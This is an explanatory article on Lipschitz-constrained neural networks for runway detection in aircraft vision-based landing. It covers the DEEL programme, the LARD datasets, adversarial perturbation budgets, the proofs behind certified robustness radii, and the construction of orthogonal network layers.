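# Lipschitz-constrained neural networks for certifiable aeronautical vision

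## Runway cameras, small image disturbances and the DEEL programme

Vision-based landing uses a camera on an aircraft, and software that interprets its pictures, to find the runway during an approach and work out the aircraft's position relative to it. The software is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that are adjusted by training on example images. Such networks find runways well in ordinary pictures, but someone with access to the network can make it miss a runway, or report one where there is none, by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

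One response is to use a Lipschitz-constrained network, whose architecture keeps its Lipschitz constant within a known limit. This constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. In a 1-Lipschitz network the factor is at most 1, so the output never changes by more than the input does under a stated norm (a way of measuring the size of a change). For some tasks, engineers can use the limit to compute how large a disturbance the network can provably tolerate without changing its answer. In the DEEL programme, laboratories and manufacturers around Toulouse have developed such networks for classifying images, labelling them pixel by pixel and, in 2026, detecting objects, including runways.

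Airliners can already land automatically, but crews use the current systems only in bad weather because they are expensive to install and maintain and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023, *LARD*). In good visibility, a pilot still has to see the runway at a set distance. A camera system could take over this task, which would matter more if airlines ever fly with one pilot on board. Airbus has built demonstrators, and the company Daedalean has published reports on runway guidance with the American and European aviation regulators but has not released its networks or training images.

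*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) follows Daedalean in dividing the task into three stages. A first network draws a box around the runway. The software crops the image to that box, and a second stage locates the runway's corners and edges. A third stage, which needs no machine learning, computes the aircraft's position and attitude from those points. The French runway datasets and detectors deal with the first stage, and if it misses the runway, the other two have no input.

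### How a detector is scored

Drawing the box is an object detection task. The network receives an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "runway" or "car") and a confidence score. Researchers judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5 with the original.

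Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for detections raises recall but tends to let in false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over the object classes. When runways are the only class, the two are equal. Under mAP@50, a box counts as a match when its IoU with the true box is at least one half, and the score runs from 0 to 100.

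The mAP@50 metric is lenient because it counts a box as correct when its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector from the widely used YOLO family that scored 96.7 at this threshold and 81.2 at an IoU of 0.75. A correctly sized box shifted sideways by a third of its width still counts as correct under mAP@50, but cropping to it without a margin would cut off part of the runway whose corners the second stage has to find.

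### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a network fail. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, give the standard definition for detectors. The attacker adds a disturbance δ to an image x whose colour values all lie between 0 and 1, and looks for the δ that maximises L(D(x + δ), y), where D is the detector, y is the true answer and L measures the kind of failure the attacker wants, such as erased boxes or invented ones. The result x + δ must still be a valid image, and the size of δ must not exceed a number ε, the perturbation budget. In practice, the attacker uses the network's weights to work out whether to raise or lower each colour value, makes the change, and repeats this step dozens of times.

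The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single value. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets an attacker change every value in the image by the full amount at once. Under an ℓ2 limit, the changes count together, and the attacker can spread them thinly across the image or concentrate them in one place. Most of the Lipschitz work in Toulouse uses ℓ2.

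A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the format of the newer runway dataset, holds 3,145,728 colour values. The square root of that number is about 1,774, so a budget of ε = 1 spread evenly changes each value by 1/1,774 of the full range. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is about 0.14 grey levels, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The same budget could instead change 65,025 values, about 2% of the image, by one grey level each, or change a single colour value from black to full brightness.

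Budgets therefore do not carry over between image sizes or between norms. On an image of 300 × 300 pixels, ε = 1 in ℓ2 comes to about half a grey level per value. A disturbance that moves every value of the large image by one grey level has a size of 1/255 in ℓ∞ but about 7 in ℓ2, so a proof for ε = 1 in ℓ2 would not cover it.

Even a budget of 1 is enough to break a conventional detector. Lébé and colleagues trained SSD, a common detector, on runway images without a Lipschitz constraint and measured a mAP@50 of 95.1 on undisturbed pictures. On a random sample of 1,000 test pictures, with ε = 1, the score fell to 16.0 under the mildest of four attacks and to 1.6 under the harshest. Some independent support comes from *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024), a Lancaster University study in which several earlier runway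 models lost a good deal of accuracy under seven attack methods. The study's own model, whose training included altered images, held up much better, and its error on synthetic images rose only from 19.5% to 21.4%. But the same attack algorithms generated the training and test disturbances, so the result gives little evidence of how the model would perform under an unfamiliar attack.

Lébé and colleagues treat attacks mainly as a stress test, because the worst disturbance of a given size shows how unstable the detector can be. This makes attacks relevant even if nobody could edit the pixels of an airliner's camera. A proof about the worst case would also cover every accidental disturbance of the same ℓ2 length. However, sensor noise of around one grey level per value already has an ℓ2 length of about 7 in the large format, and haze or glare on the lens can change the picture far more. Random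 noise is much less harmful than an attack of equal length, but a guarantee at ε = 1 would not apply to noise of this length.

### Two meanings of "certification"

Machine learning researchers and aviation regulators mean different things by "certificate". In machine learning, a robustness certificate is a proof that no disturbance up to a stated size changes a network's output beyond a stated tolerance. The proof applies to one network and one image, and the largest size for which it holds is the certified radius for that image. A network that withstands a set of attacks has only empirical robustness, which proves nothing about attacks that nobody tried.

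Published certificates for Lipschitz-constrained networks cover image labels, pixel maps and prediction sets (lists of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability). Lébé and colleagues published Lipschitz-constrained runway detectors in July 2026, but reported only empirical results for them. They leave certification to future work because a proof would have to account for the positions of the predicted boxes and the steps that filter them, as well as the class.

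Aircraft certification is a regulator's approval of an aircraft or one of its systems. Under the rules in *Airworthiness and environmental protection* (2018), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), even the design of a part normally needs a certificate. Engineers in the Toulouse programme described certification in ANITI's *THEME 6* (2020) as the evaluation of an argument, in which the applicant must convince the authority that the whole system, including its architecture, settings and means of limiting the damage from a fault, meets the required objectives. A robustness certificate could be one piece of evidence in this argument but could not replace it, because a network can be provably stable on an image and still be wrong about where the runway is.

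### DEEL, ANITI and IRT Saint Exupéry

DEEL stands for "Dependable and Explainable Learning". According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*, the programme was conceived in September 2017, and work began in France in September 2018 and in Quebec in May 2019. IRT Saint Exupéry is a technological research institute in Toulouse where academic researchers and industry engineers work together on one site. According to its *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), DEEL aims to help manufacturers secure critical systems by obtaining guarantees on the performance of their AI functions.

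Since 2019 DEEL has also belonged to the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI), which describes itself as one of nine AI clusters accredited by the French government. ANITI funds research chairs and larger joint programmes. It lists DEEL among the joint programmes and describes its subject as certifiable AI for critical embedded systems, using "certifiable" in the regulator's sense.

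DEEL and ANITI draw on both public and private money. IRT Saint Exupéry reports that DEEL's first phase, from 2018 to 2023, had a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry; a second, four-year phase began in January 2024. *A center of excellence in Trustworthy AI* (Gratton and Redon, 2024) gives a planned budget of €90 million for ANITI as a whole: €30 million from industry, €20 million from academic institutions, €20 million from the national research agency, €10 million from the region and €10 million from elsewhere. The industrial and regional sums were targets at that point. A government announcement on info.gouv.fr also lists the state's €20 million, as part of €360 million for the nine clusters. DEEL's Quebec arm is smaller and has its own partners. *DEEL*, a page by IID, the data institute at Université Laval, puts the investment there at 6.7 million dollars,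 shared between public bodies and the companies Thales, CAE, Bombardier and Bell. The Quebec arm's first phase was due to end in December 2025, and a second is planned for 2026–2031.

DEEL also involves industries outside aerospace. In 2020 its working group on safety approvals for aircraft and other systems had eleven partners from aerospace, cars, rail and energy, including Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, Continental, the French railway company SNCF and the electricity company EDF. Mathieu Serrurier, a professor in Toulouse, and Franck Mamalet of IRT Saint Exupéry lead an ANITI chair on 1-Lipschitz networks. Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus is a co-chair, and the industrial partners are Airbus, SNCF, Thales and Renault.

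Several of the vision papers have authors who work for rail companies. Vincent Lébé, first author of the 2026 detector paper, works partly at the train manufacturer Alstom. A co-author, Thomas Massena of SNCF, is also first author of the programme's paper on certificates for pixel maps and has contributed to its work on network layers. The detector paper reports tests on runway images and on street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The mathematics and the layers are the same for trains, so "aeronautical" describes only the runway data and one intended use.

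### The LARD runway images

In 2023 there were almost no public images of runways taken from the front of a landing aircraft, so Ducoffe and colleagues, from Airbus, the aerospace laboratory ONERA, the engineering firm Scalian and IRT Saint Exupéry, created a dataset called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Most of its images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery as a camera would see it from a chosen position. Someone marks the geographic coordinates of a runway's four corners once, and a geometric projection then calculates where those corners appear in every image of that runway.

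The team drew the camera positions from an "approach cone" that extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the point where the aircraft aims to touch down, up to 4° to either side of the centreline, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8°. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at airports absent from the training set, and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. IRT Saint Exupéry's project page later listed totals of over 17,000 synthetic and 1,800 real images.

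This first version is restricted to clear daylight, to runways in full view with the standard striped threshold marking, and to positions from which the aircraft could be approaching only one runway. The last restriction is serious because, according to Bougacha and colleagues, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Their second version, LARD 2.0, appeared in 2026 and covers 260 of the world's 300 busiest airports, leaving out those without usable imagery. For each of nearly 980 runways, they chose ten random camera poses in each of three distance bands and rendered the views with three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). After they discarded faulty renderings, such as views from inside a hillside, about 110,000 images of 1024 × 1024 pixels remained. Half the airports are used for training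 and half for testing.

When several runways are in view, someone must decide which ones a detector should report. Bougacha and colleagues label a runway as a normal target if the aircraft is within its approach limits, and put it in a separate group if the aircraft is just outside them. This choice has a large effect on scores. A detector trained to report both groups reached an mAP@50 of 87.0 when only normal targets counted as correct, compared with 96.7 for the same kind of detector trained only on normal targets.

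LARD 2.0 still leaves out night and bad weather, and it covers the approach only from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, so the last seconds before touchdown are missing. All five of its image sources are synthetic. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result, but the test images came from the same five sources, so it is unclear how much of that performance would carry over to a real camera.

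## How a known Lipschitz constant yields a certificate

A robustness certificate for an image classifier requires only the network's Lipschitz constant and the gap between its two highest scores. The constant is the same for every image, and running the network on an image gives its scores. Once the constant is known, certifying a new image takes one subtraction and one division after that run.

A function f satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

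‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The double bars on both sides stand for Euclidean (ℓ2) length. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that satisfies the inequality. Any larger number also satisfies it, so an overestimate is still a valid bound. The function 3x has a constant of 3, while x² has none over the whole number line because its slope grows without limit.

A classifier's final label cannot satisfy the Lipschitz condition, because it jumps from one class to another at a boundary, however small the change in the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of this research, therefore applies the condition to the classifier's scores. The classifier computes one raw score per class, before any conversion into probabilities, and picks the class with the highest score.

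### The certificate and its proof

Suppose the network gives an image x the scores F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on, and class y has the highest. The margin M is the gap between F_y(x) and the next highest score. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that if the vector of all scores is L-Lipschitz, no disturbance to x shorter than M / (√2·L) can change the predicted class.

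1. Add a disturbance δ to the image and write Δ for the resulting change in the score vector. The Lipschitz condition gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ L·‖δ‖.
2. For another class j to draw level with y, it must make up its whole deficit, which is at least M. So Δ_j − Δ_y ≥ M.
3. For any two numbers a and b, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side exceeds the left by (a + b)². Hence Δ_j − Δ_y ≤ √2·√(Δ_j² + Δ_y²). That last square root is at most ‖Δ‖, which also counts the changes in all the other scores.
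4. Together these give M ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖, or ‖δ‖ ≥ M / (√2·L). Any shorter disturbance leaves y in front.

Suppose a network with L = 1 scores an image 1.5 for "runway", 0.8 for "taxiway" and 0.1 for "road". The margin is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The smallest change in the scores that closes this margin lowers the runway score by 0.35 and raises the taxiway score by 0.35, so that both reach 1.15. This moves the score vector by √(0.35² + 0.35²), which equals the certified radius. Lowering the runway score alone would take a movement of 0.7.

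A disturbance of length 0.49, spread evenly over a 32 × 32 pixel colour image (a common size in research benchmarks), changes each colour value by about 2.3 grey levels.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proved that the same argument works in any ℓp norm, with √2 replaced by 2 to the power (p − 1)/p. That factor is 2 when ℓ∞ measures both the disturbance and the change in the scores. The constant L also depends on the norm, so a network with a constant of 1 in ℓ2 may have a much larger one in ℓ∞.

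The theorem covers a single list of class scores, so it does not certify the boxes that a runway detector returns.

### When each score has its own bound

Some networks guarantee only the weaker property that each score is L-Lipschitz when taken alone. A disturbance δ could then both lower the top score by L·‖δ‖ and raise a rival by the same amount. The gap can close by 2L·‖δ‖, so the certified radius is M / (2L). In the example above, the radius would drop from 0.49 to 0.35.

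*Example 4*, a tutorial for the DEEL programme's software library, uses this design for a network that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten classes. Each of the ten scores is 1-Lipschitz, and the tutorial's formula divides the margin by 2. The plotting code further down the same page divides by √2 instead, which overstates the radius by 41%. Treating the ten scores as one vector would give a valid but smaller radius. The individual bounds guarantee only that the vector's constant is at most √10, so the first theorem would divide the margin by about 4.5.

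A formula from Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, contains both divisors. Their network is 1-Lipschitz up to its last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum with its own row of weights, w_i. The gap between the scores of classes y and i can then change by at most ‖w_y − w_i‖ per unit of disturbance, and the certified radius is the smallest value of

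(F_y(x) − F_i(x)) / ‖w_y − w_i‖

over all the rival classes i. If the rows have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, every divisor is √2. If the rows have length 1 but may point anywhere, the divisor ranges from near 0, for two classes with almost the same weights, up to 2 for rows that point in opposite directions.

The class that limits the radius is not always the runner-up. A rival 0.7 behind with a divisor of 1 allows a radius of 0.7, while one 1.0 behind with a divisor of 2 allows only 0.5. Singla and colleagues stopped requiring the rows to be at right angles because, with a hundred classes, learning about one class then changed the weights of all the others. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with that many classes, removing the requirement raised one network's ordinary accuracy by 4.80 percentage points and its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 4.71.

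With two classes, a network can use a single score f(x) whose sign gives the predicted class. The certified radius is then |f(x)| / L, with no extra factor, because the prediction depends on only one score.

### Why the constants of successive layers multiply

All of this assumes that someone knows L. A network is a chain of layers in which each takes the previous one's output as its input. If a first layer g has constant L₁ and a second layer f has constant L₂, then

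‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖x − x′‖.

The two layers together therefore have a constant of at most L₁·L₂. Repeating the step for each further layer bounds the whole network's constant by the product of the layer constants.

The constant of a single layer is usually easy to find. A linear layer, which computes weighted sums, has a constant equal to its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector. Fixed numbers added to the sums do not affect the constant because they cancel out when two outputs are compared. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. Attention layers, the core of transformer networks, are an exception, and Brau and colleagues note that the standard form has no finite constant.

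The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid bound because it allows for the worst case at every layer, but the worst cases rarely coincide. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal movements tenfold and shrinks vertical ones to a tenth, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, yet the two layers together return every vector unchanged, so their combined constant is 1.

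Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how far the product exceeds the true Lipschitz constant in trained networks. They used small networks with two inputs so that they could estimate the true constant by searching a fine grid of inputs for the steepest slope.

| Layers | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 |
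| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant hardly grew with depth, while the bound grew almost six-hundredfold. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most lines up, after the activation function, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if these directions were random and each layer stretched one direction far more than the rest, each activation function would reduce the true constant by a factor of about π. For a network with five linear layers, the product would then be about a hundred times too large.

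For AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, the product came to 36.2 million. Their refined method lowered it only to 5.45 million, and they left open how far below this the true constant lies. With L = 36.2 million, even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.0000002. Changing one colour value by one grey level is a disturbance about 20,000 times larger. The problem persists in newer designs. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.22 million for such products across a collection of ResNet-18 classifiers, although its treatment of convolutions makes them estimates rather than proven bounds.

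Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how a loose bound affects certificates. On a small, conventionally trained image classifier, their computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one grey level in about nine pixels. They then trained the same network to keep its margins large relative to this bound. The bound was then only 1.4 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. That is slightly larger than 0.97, the median size of the disturbances that an attack needed to fool the conventionally trained version.

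Computing the exact constant instead is impractical. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with two linear layers and one ReLU layer between them, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or blocks it, and the steepest slope depends on the combination, of which there can be 2ⁿ for n units.

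The product bound holds for any activation function with a constant of 1, so it ignores that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. LipSDP uses this property to give much tighter bounds, but it has to solve a large optimisation problem over matrices. According to Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, applying LipSDP to very large networks is still an open research question, and the faster alternatives, including their own, give somewhat looser bounds.

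A Lipschitz-constrained network avoids the calculation. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product of these constants is at most 1 at any depth. These layers are usually orthogonal, which also stops the signal from shrinking as it passes through.

### A large margin and a small one on the same image

A constant of 1 does not by itself make a network robust. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, a paper from the DEEL programme, point out that dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its constant L produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same answers and the same weaknesses. The margins shrink by the same factor as the constant, so M / L is unchanged. To get large radii, engineers have to train the network with a loss function suited to producing large margins while the constant is held down.

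A margin therefore also means little when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They plotted how the margin changes as the image moves away from the original, both in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and in a random direction perpendicular to it.

For ResNet-56, an ordinary classifier, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. ResNet-56 had a margin thirty times larger, but its answer changed at less than a third of the 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.07 changes each colour value by about a third of a grey level, and 0.24 changes it by just over one.

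The margin of ResNet-56, the ordinary network, fell by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, an average rate of about 146 per unit. Since a margin cannot fall faster than √2·L, the network's Lipschitz constant L must be at least about 100. The two distances are different kinds of evidence, since a search found a failure at 0.07, while 0.24 is a proven minimum distance to any failure. Both come from a single image, and they do not show which network classifies more images correctly.

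### When the certificate equals the true distance

The best possible certificate for an image is its distance to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network's answer changes. The Lipschitz certificate is never larger than this distance and is often smaller.

The case of two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score f shows why. The boundary is where f equals 0. Let x* be the boundary point nearest to x. Then

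|f(x)| = |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ ‖x − x*‖,

so the certificate |f(x)| is at most the true distance. The two are equal if f drops by exactly one unit for each unit of distance on the way to the boundary. A function that does this everywhere is a signed distance function: its size is the distance to the boundary, and its sign tells which side x is on. Its gradient, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase, has length 1 almost everywhere. The exceptions are places such as points equally far from two parts of the boundary, where no single direction is steepest.

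For example, let f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1. The gradient is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. At the point (3, 4) the score is 4, and the boundary is exactly 4 away. Halving the function leaves every classification unchanged and keeps it 1-Lipschitz, but the gradient now has length 0.5 and the certificate at the same point is 2, half the true distance, which is still 4.

Béthune and colleagues proved that signed distance functions give the largest certificates of any 1-Lipschitz functions with the same boundary. An attacker who knows such a function needs no search, because a single step of length |f(x)| along the gradient, towards the boundary, lands exactly on it. They also showed that the constraint does not limit where the boundary can run, since for practically any way of dividing inputs into two classes, some 1-Lipschitz function with a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere gives the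 same answers. The ideal runway classifier's boundary is unknown, however, so training can only approximate this function.

With more than two classes, the margin M of a 1-Lipschitz score vector falls by at most √2 per unit of distance the input moves. The certified radius M/√2 is exact only if the margin falls at this maximum rate all the way to the nearest decision boundary.

Trained networks do not reach this ideal. DEEL compared its clothing classifier's certificates with the smallest successful disturbances that a strong attack found, on one correctly classified image from each of the ten classes. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius. The attack distance ranged from 1.6 times the certificate (5.18 against 3.149) to 6.5 times (0.66 against 0.101). The attack may miss the smallest successful disturbance, so the true distance lies between the certificate and the attack distance.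 Part of the gap arises because the network does not use the full slope of 1 that its design permits; the steepest slope DEEL measured on a batch of test images was 0.80. The divisor of 2 also assumes that two scores change at the maximum rate in opposite directions, which a real disturbance may be unable to cause.

### Stable answers can be wrong

The theorem guarantees only that class y, the class the network scored highest, stays highest within the certified radius. The proof doesn't use the correct label, so the guarantee holds even when the prediction is wrong. If the image in the earlier example had actually shown a taxiway, the prediction "runway" would still have a margin of 0.7 and a certified radius of 0.49, and the network would also misclassify every image within that distance.

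A classifier that gives every image the same scores, with "runway" always highest, has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so its certified radius is infinite for every image. Large certified radii alone therefore don't show that a network is useful.

A network without a certificate is not necessarily fragile. Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and a linear classifier has an exact certificate for every input even when all its certified radii are tiny.

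Because a stable answer can still be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Suppose that a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and that 60 of the correctly classified images and 5 of the 10 misclassified ones have radii of at least ε. Its certified accuracy at ε is 60%, although 65 of its answers are provably stable. Calculating certified accuracy requires labelled images. During an approach, the software can compute the radius for each new picture but has no true label, so a large radius does not show whether the answer is correct.

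## Building layers that cannot amplify a disturbance

A convolutional network, the usual design for images, alternates linear layers with activation functions, and most versions also contain pooling, normalisation and shortcut connections. To make the whole network 1-Lipschitz, engineers have to rescale or replace every part whose constant can exceed 1. Shrinking the weights would be enough, but it would also shrink the differences that the network needs to tell images apart. It is hard to hold the constant at 1 while preserving as much of those differences as possible.

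### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation divides a linear layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value, written ‖W‖, which brings the layer's Lipschitz constant to 1. Finding all the singular values of a large matrix at every training step would be slow, so programs estimate only the largest, by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply v by W, then by the transpose Wᵀ, and rescale the result to length 1.
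3. Repeat step 2. The length of Wv approaches ‖W‖.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. If the two largest values are 2 and 1, the part along the first direction grows four times as much as the part along the second in every round and soon dominates. Training changes the weights only slightly at each step, so a program can keep v from the previous step and run only a few more rounds. Brau and colleagues note that the estimate approaches ‖W‖ from below, so stopping early leaves the layer's constant slightly above 1.

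Spectral normalisation controls only the direction that the layer stretches most. Prach and Lampert (2022) explain what happens to the other directions in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. If a normalised layer has singular values of 1 and 0.5, it preserves movements in one direction and halves them in the other. The next layer preserves a different direction, so few signals get through many layers intact. A signal halved by ten successive layers ends up at about a thousandth of its original length.

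Training has the same problem. The program adjusts the weights by computing the gradient of the error at the output and passing it back through the layers, multiplying by each transposed matrix. The gradient shrinks at every layer, so the earliest layers receive almost no information about how their weights should change. The bound of 1 remains valid, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is far lower, so its margins and certified radii are small too.

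### Björck orthogonalisation

An orthogonal layer avoids this loss because all its singular values equal 1. DEEL's layers usually reach this state with an iteration that Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie published in 1971. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, a description of one of DEEL's software libraries, give it as

W_{t+1} = (1 + β)·W_t − β·W_t·W_tᵀ·W_t,

where β can be at most 1/2, the value that converges fastest. The product W_t·W_tᵀ·W_t has the same singular directions as W_t, with each singular value cubed. With β = 1/2, each step therefore leaves the directions alone and replaces every singular value s by 1.5s − 0.5s³.

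A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688 after one step, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. A value of 1 stays at 1. Very small values take longer because they grow by only about 50% at each step. A value of 0.01 reaches 0.89 after twelve steps and passes 0.99 after fourteen.

Stopping the Björck iteration early keeps the layer's bound intact, because 1.5s − 0.5s³ never exceeds 1 for a positive singular value s. Values that have not yet converged lie below 1, so the layer weakens some of the signal. A Björck step also corrects small errors left by power iteration. If spectral normalisation leaves a singular value at 1.05, one step brings it to 0.996.

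During training, the program stores an unconstrained matrix and computes the orthogonal one from it at each step. Gradient descent adjusts the unconstrained matrix by working backwards through the iterations. The network runs with the orthogonal matrix, so it always stays within its bound. An older approach adds a penalty to the training error for weights that are not orthogonal, which pulls them towards orthogonality but does not guarantee that they reach it.

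*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), by largely the same team, compares four ways of making the matrices orthogonal in one small network. Björck's iteration and QR factorisation, which makes the columns orthogonal one at a time, performed about equally well. Cholesky factorisation was much faster per step but gave lower accuracy, and its results were orthogonal only to within about 5%. A method based on the matrix exponential was slow because it needs square matrices and most of the network's were rectangular. The team kept Björck's iteration, which suits graphics processors because it uses only matrix multiplications. They found that 12 steps were enough, whereas earlier work had used 20 or 25.

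A rectangular matrix can be orthogonal only in a limited sense. A layer with more outputs than inputs can preserve the length of every input. If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, it has to discard some directions and preserves lengths only in those it keeps, but, as Li and colleagues note, it still preserves the length of the gradient during backpropagation.

### Why convolutions are harder

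A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across an image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the weights and adds the products. Inside the network, each position holds a list of numbers called channels (a colour image has three). A 3 × 3 kernel that turns 64 channels into 64 new ones has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights.

A convolution is a linear operation, so it can be written as a matrix. For a 224 × 224 image with 64 channels, that matrix would have 3.2 million rows and as many columns, far too many for Björck's iteration. The same kernel weights also recur at every position, so if the matrix entries were changed independently, the matrix would generally no longer represent a convolution.

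Orthogonalising the kernel's weights as a matrix with 64 rows and 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 columns isn't enough to prevent amplification, because neighbouring positions of the kernel overlap and count the same pixel several times. For example, a one-dimensional kernel with the weights 0.707 and 0.707 has length 1, but it turns a long row of ones into a row of 1.414s, stretching the signal by 41%. With a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, each pixel enters nine sums, and the signal's length can grow by a factor of up to 3.

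Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can shift the image and invert its values, but it cannot detect edges. A useful orthogonal convolution therefore has to mix channels as well as positions.

The theorem assumes circular padding, which treats the left and right edges of the image as neighbours. Most proofs about orthogonal convolutions make the same assumption, although many networks pad the image with zeros instead. The layer remains 1-Lipschitz with zero padding, because adding zeros does not change the norm of the input and cropping the output cannot increase its norm. However, the layer loses some signal near the borders.

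### RKO, BCOP and adaptive orthogonal convolution

Reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation (RKO) writes the kernel as a matrix, orthogonalises that matrix, and scales the result down to allow for the overlap between input patches. For a 3 × 3 kernel, dividing by 3 would be safe. The resulting layer is 1-Lipschitz but not orthogonal, so it weakens most signals.

Boissin and colleagues proved that RKO needs no correction when the kernel's width equals its stride, the number of pixels it moves at each step. A 2 × 2 kernel with a stride of 2 divides the image into non-overlapping tiles. The convolution amounts to rearranging the pixels into these tiles and multiplying each tile by an orthogonal matrix, and both operations preserve length. But such a layer never combines pixels from different tiles.

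Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles overlapping kernels by assembling them from tiny pieces:

1. Use Björck's iteration to produce a matrix N₀ with c rows and c/2 perpendicular columns of length 1, where c is the number of channels. Compute N = N₀·N₀ᵀ. Multiplying a pixel's channels by N keeps the part that lies in a certain half of the channel space, and multiplying by I − N keeps the remaining part.
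2. Build a kernel one pixel high and two wide from the pair [N, I − N]. It adds one part of a pixel to the complementary part of its neighbour.
3. Build kernels two pixels high and one wide in the same way.
4. For a k × k kernel, combine k − 1 kernels of each shape with one orthogonal 1 × 1 kernel, which only mixes channels.

The two-pixel kernel in effect leaves half of the channel content in place and shifts the other half by one pixel. It doesn't lose or duplicate any content, so it preserves length. Combining the kernel with its transpose confirms this. The result has three terms, N(I − N), N² + (I − N)² and (I − N)N. Since N² = N, these equal 0, I and 0, which together form the kernel that leaves an image unchanged.

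Li and colleagues join the pieces by block convolution, which computes a single kernel with the same effect as two convolutions in a row. The weights combine like the coefficients of two polynomials being multiplied. Combining kernels of widths a and b gives a kernel of width a + b − 1, so a 3 × 3 kernel is built from two horizontal pieces, two vertical ones and the 1 × 1 kernel. The finished network runs one ordinary convolution instead of five.

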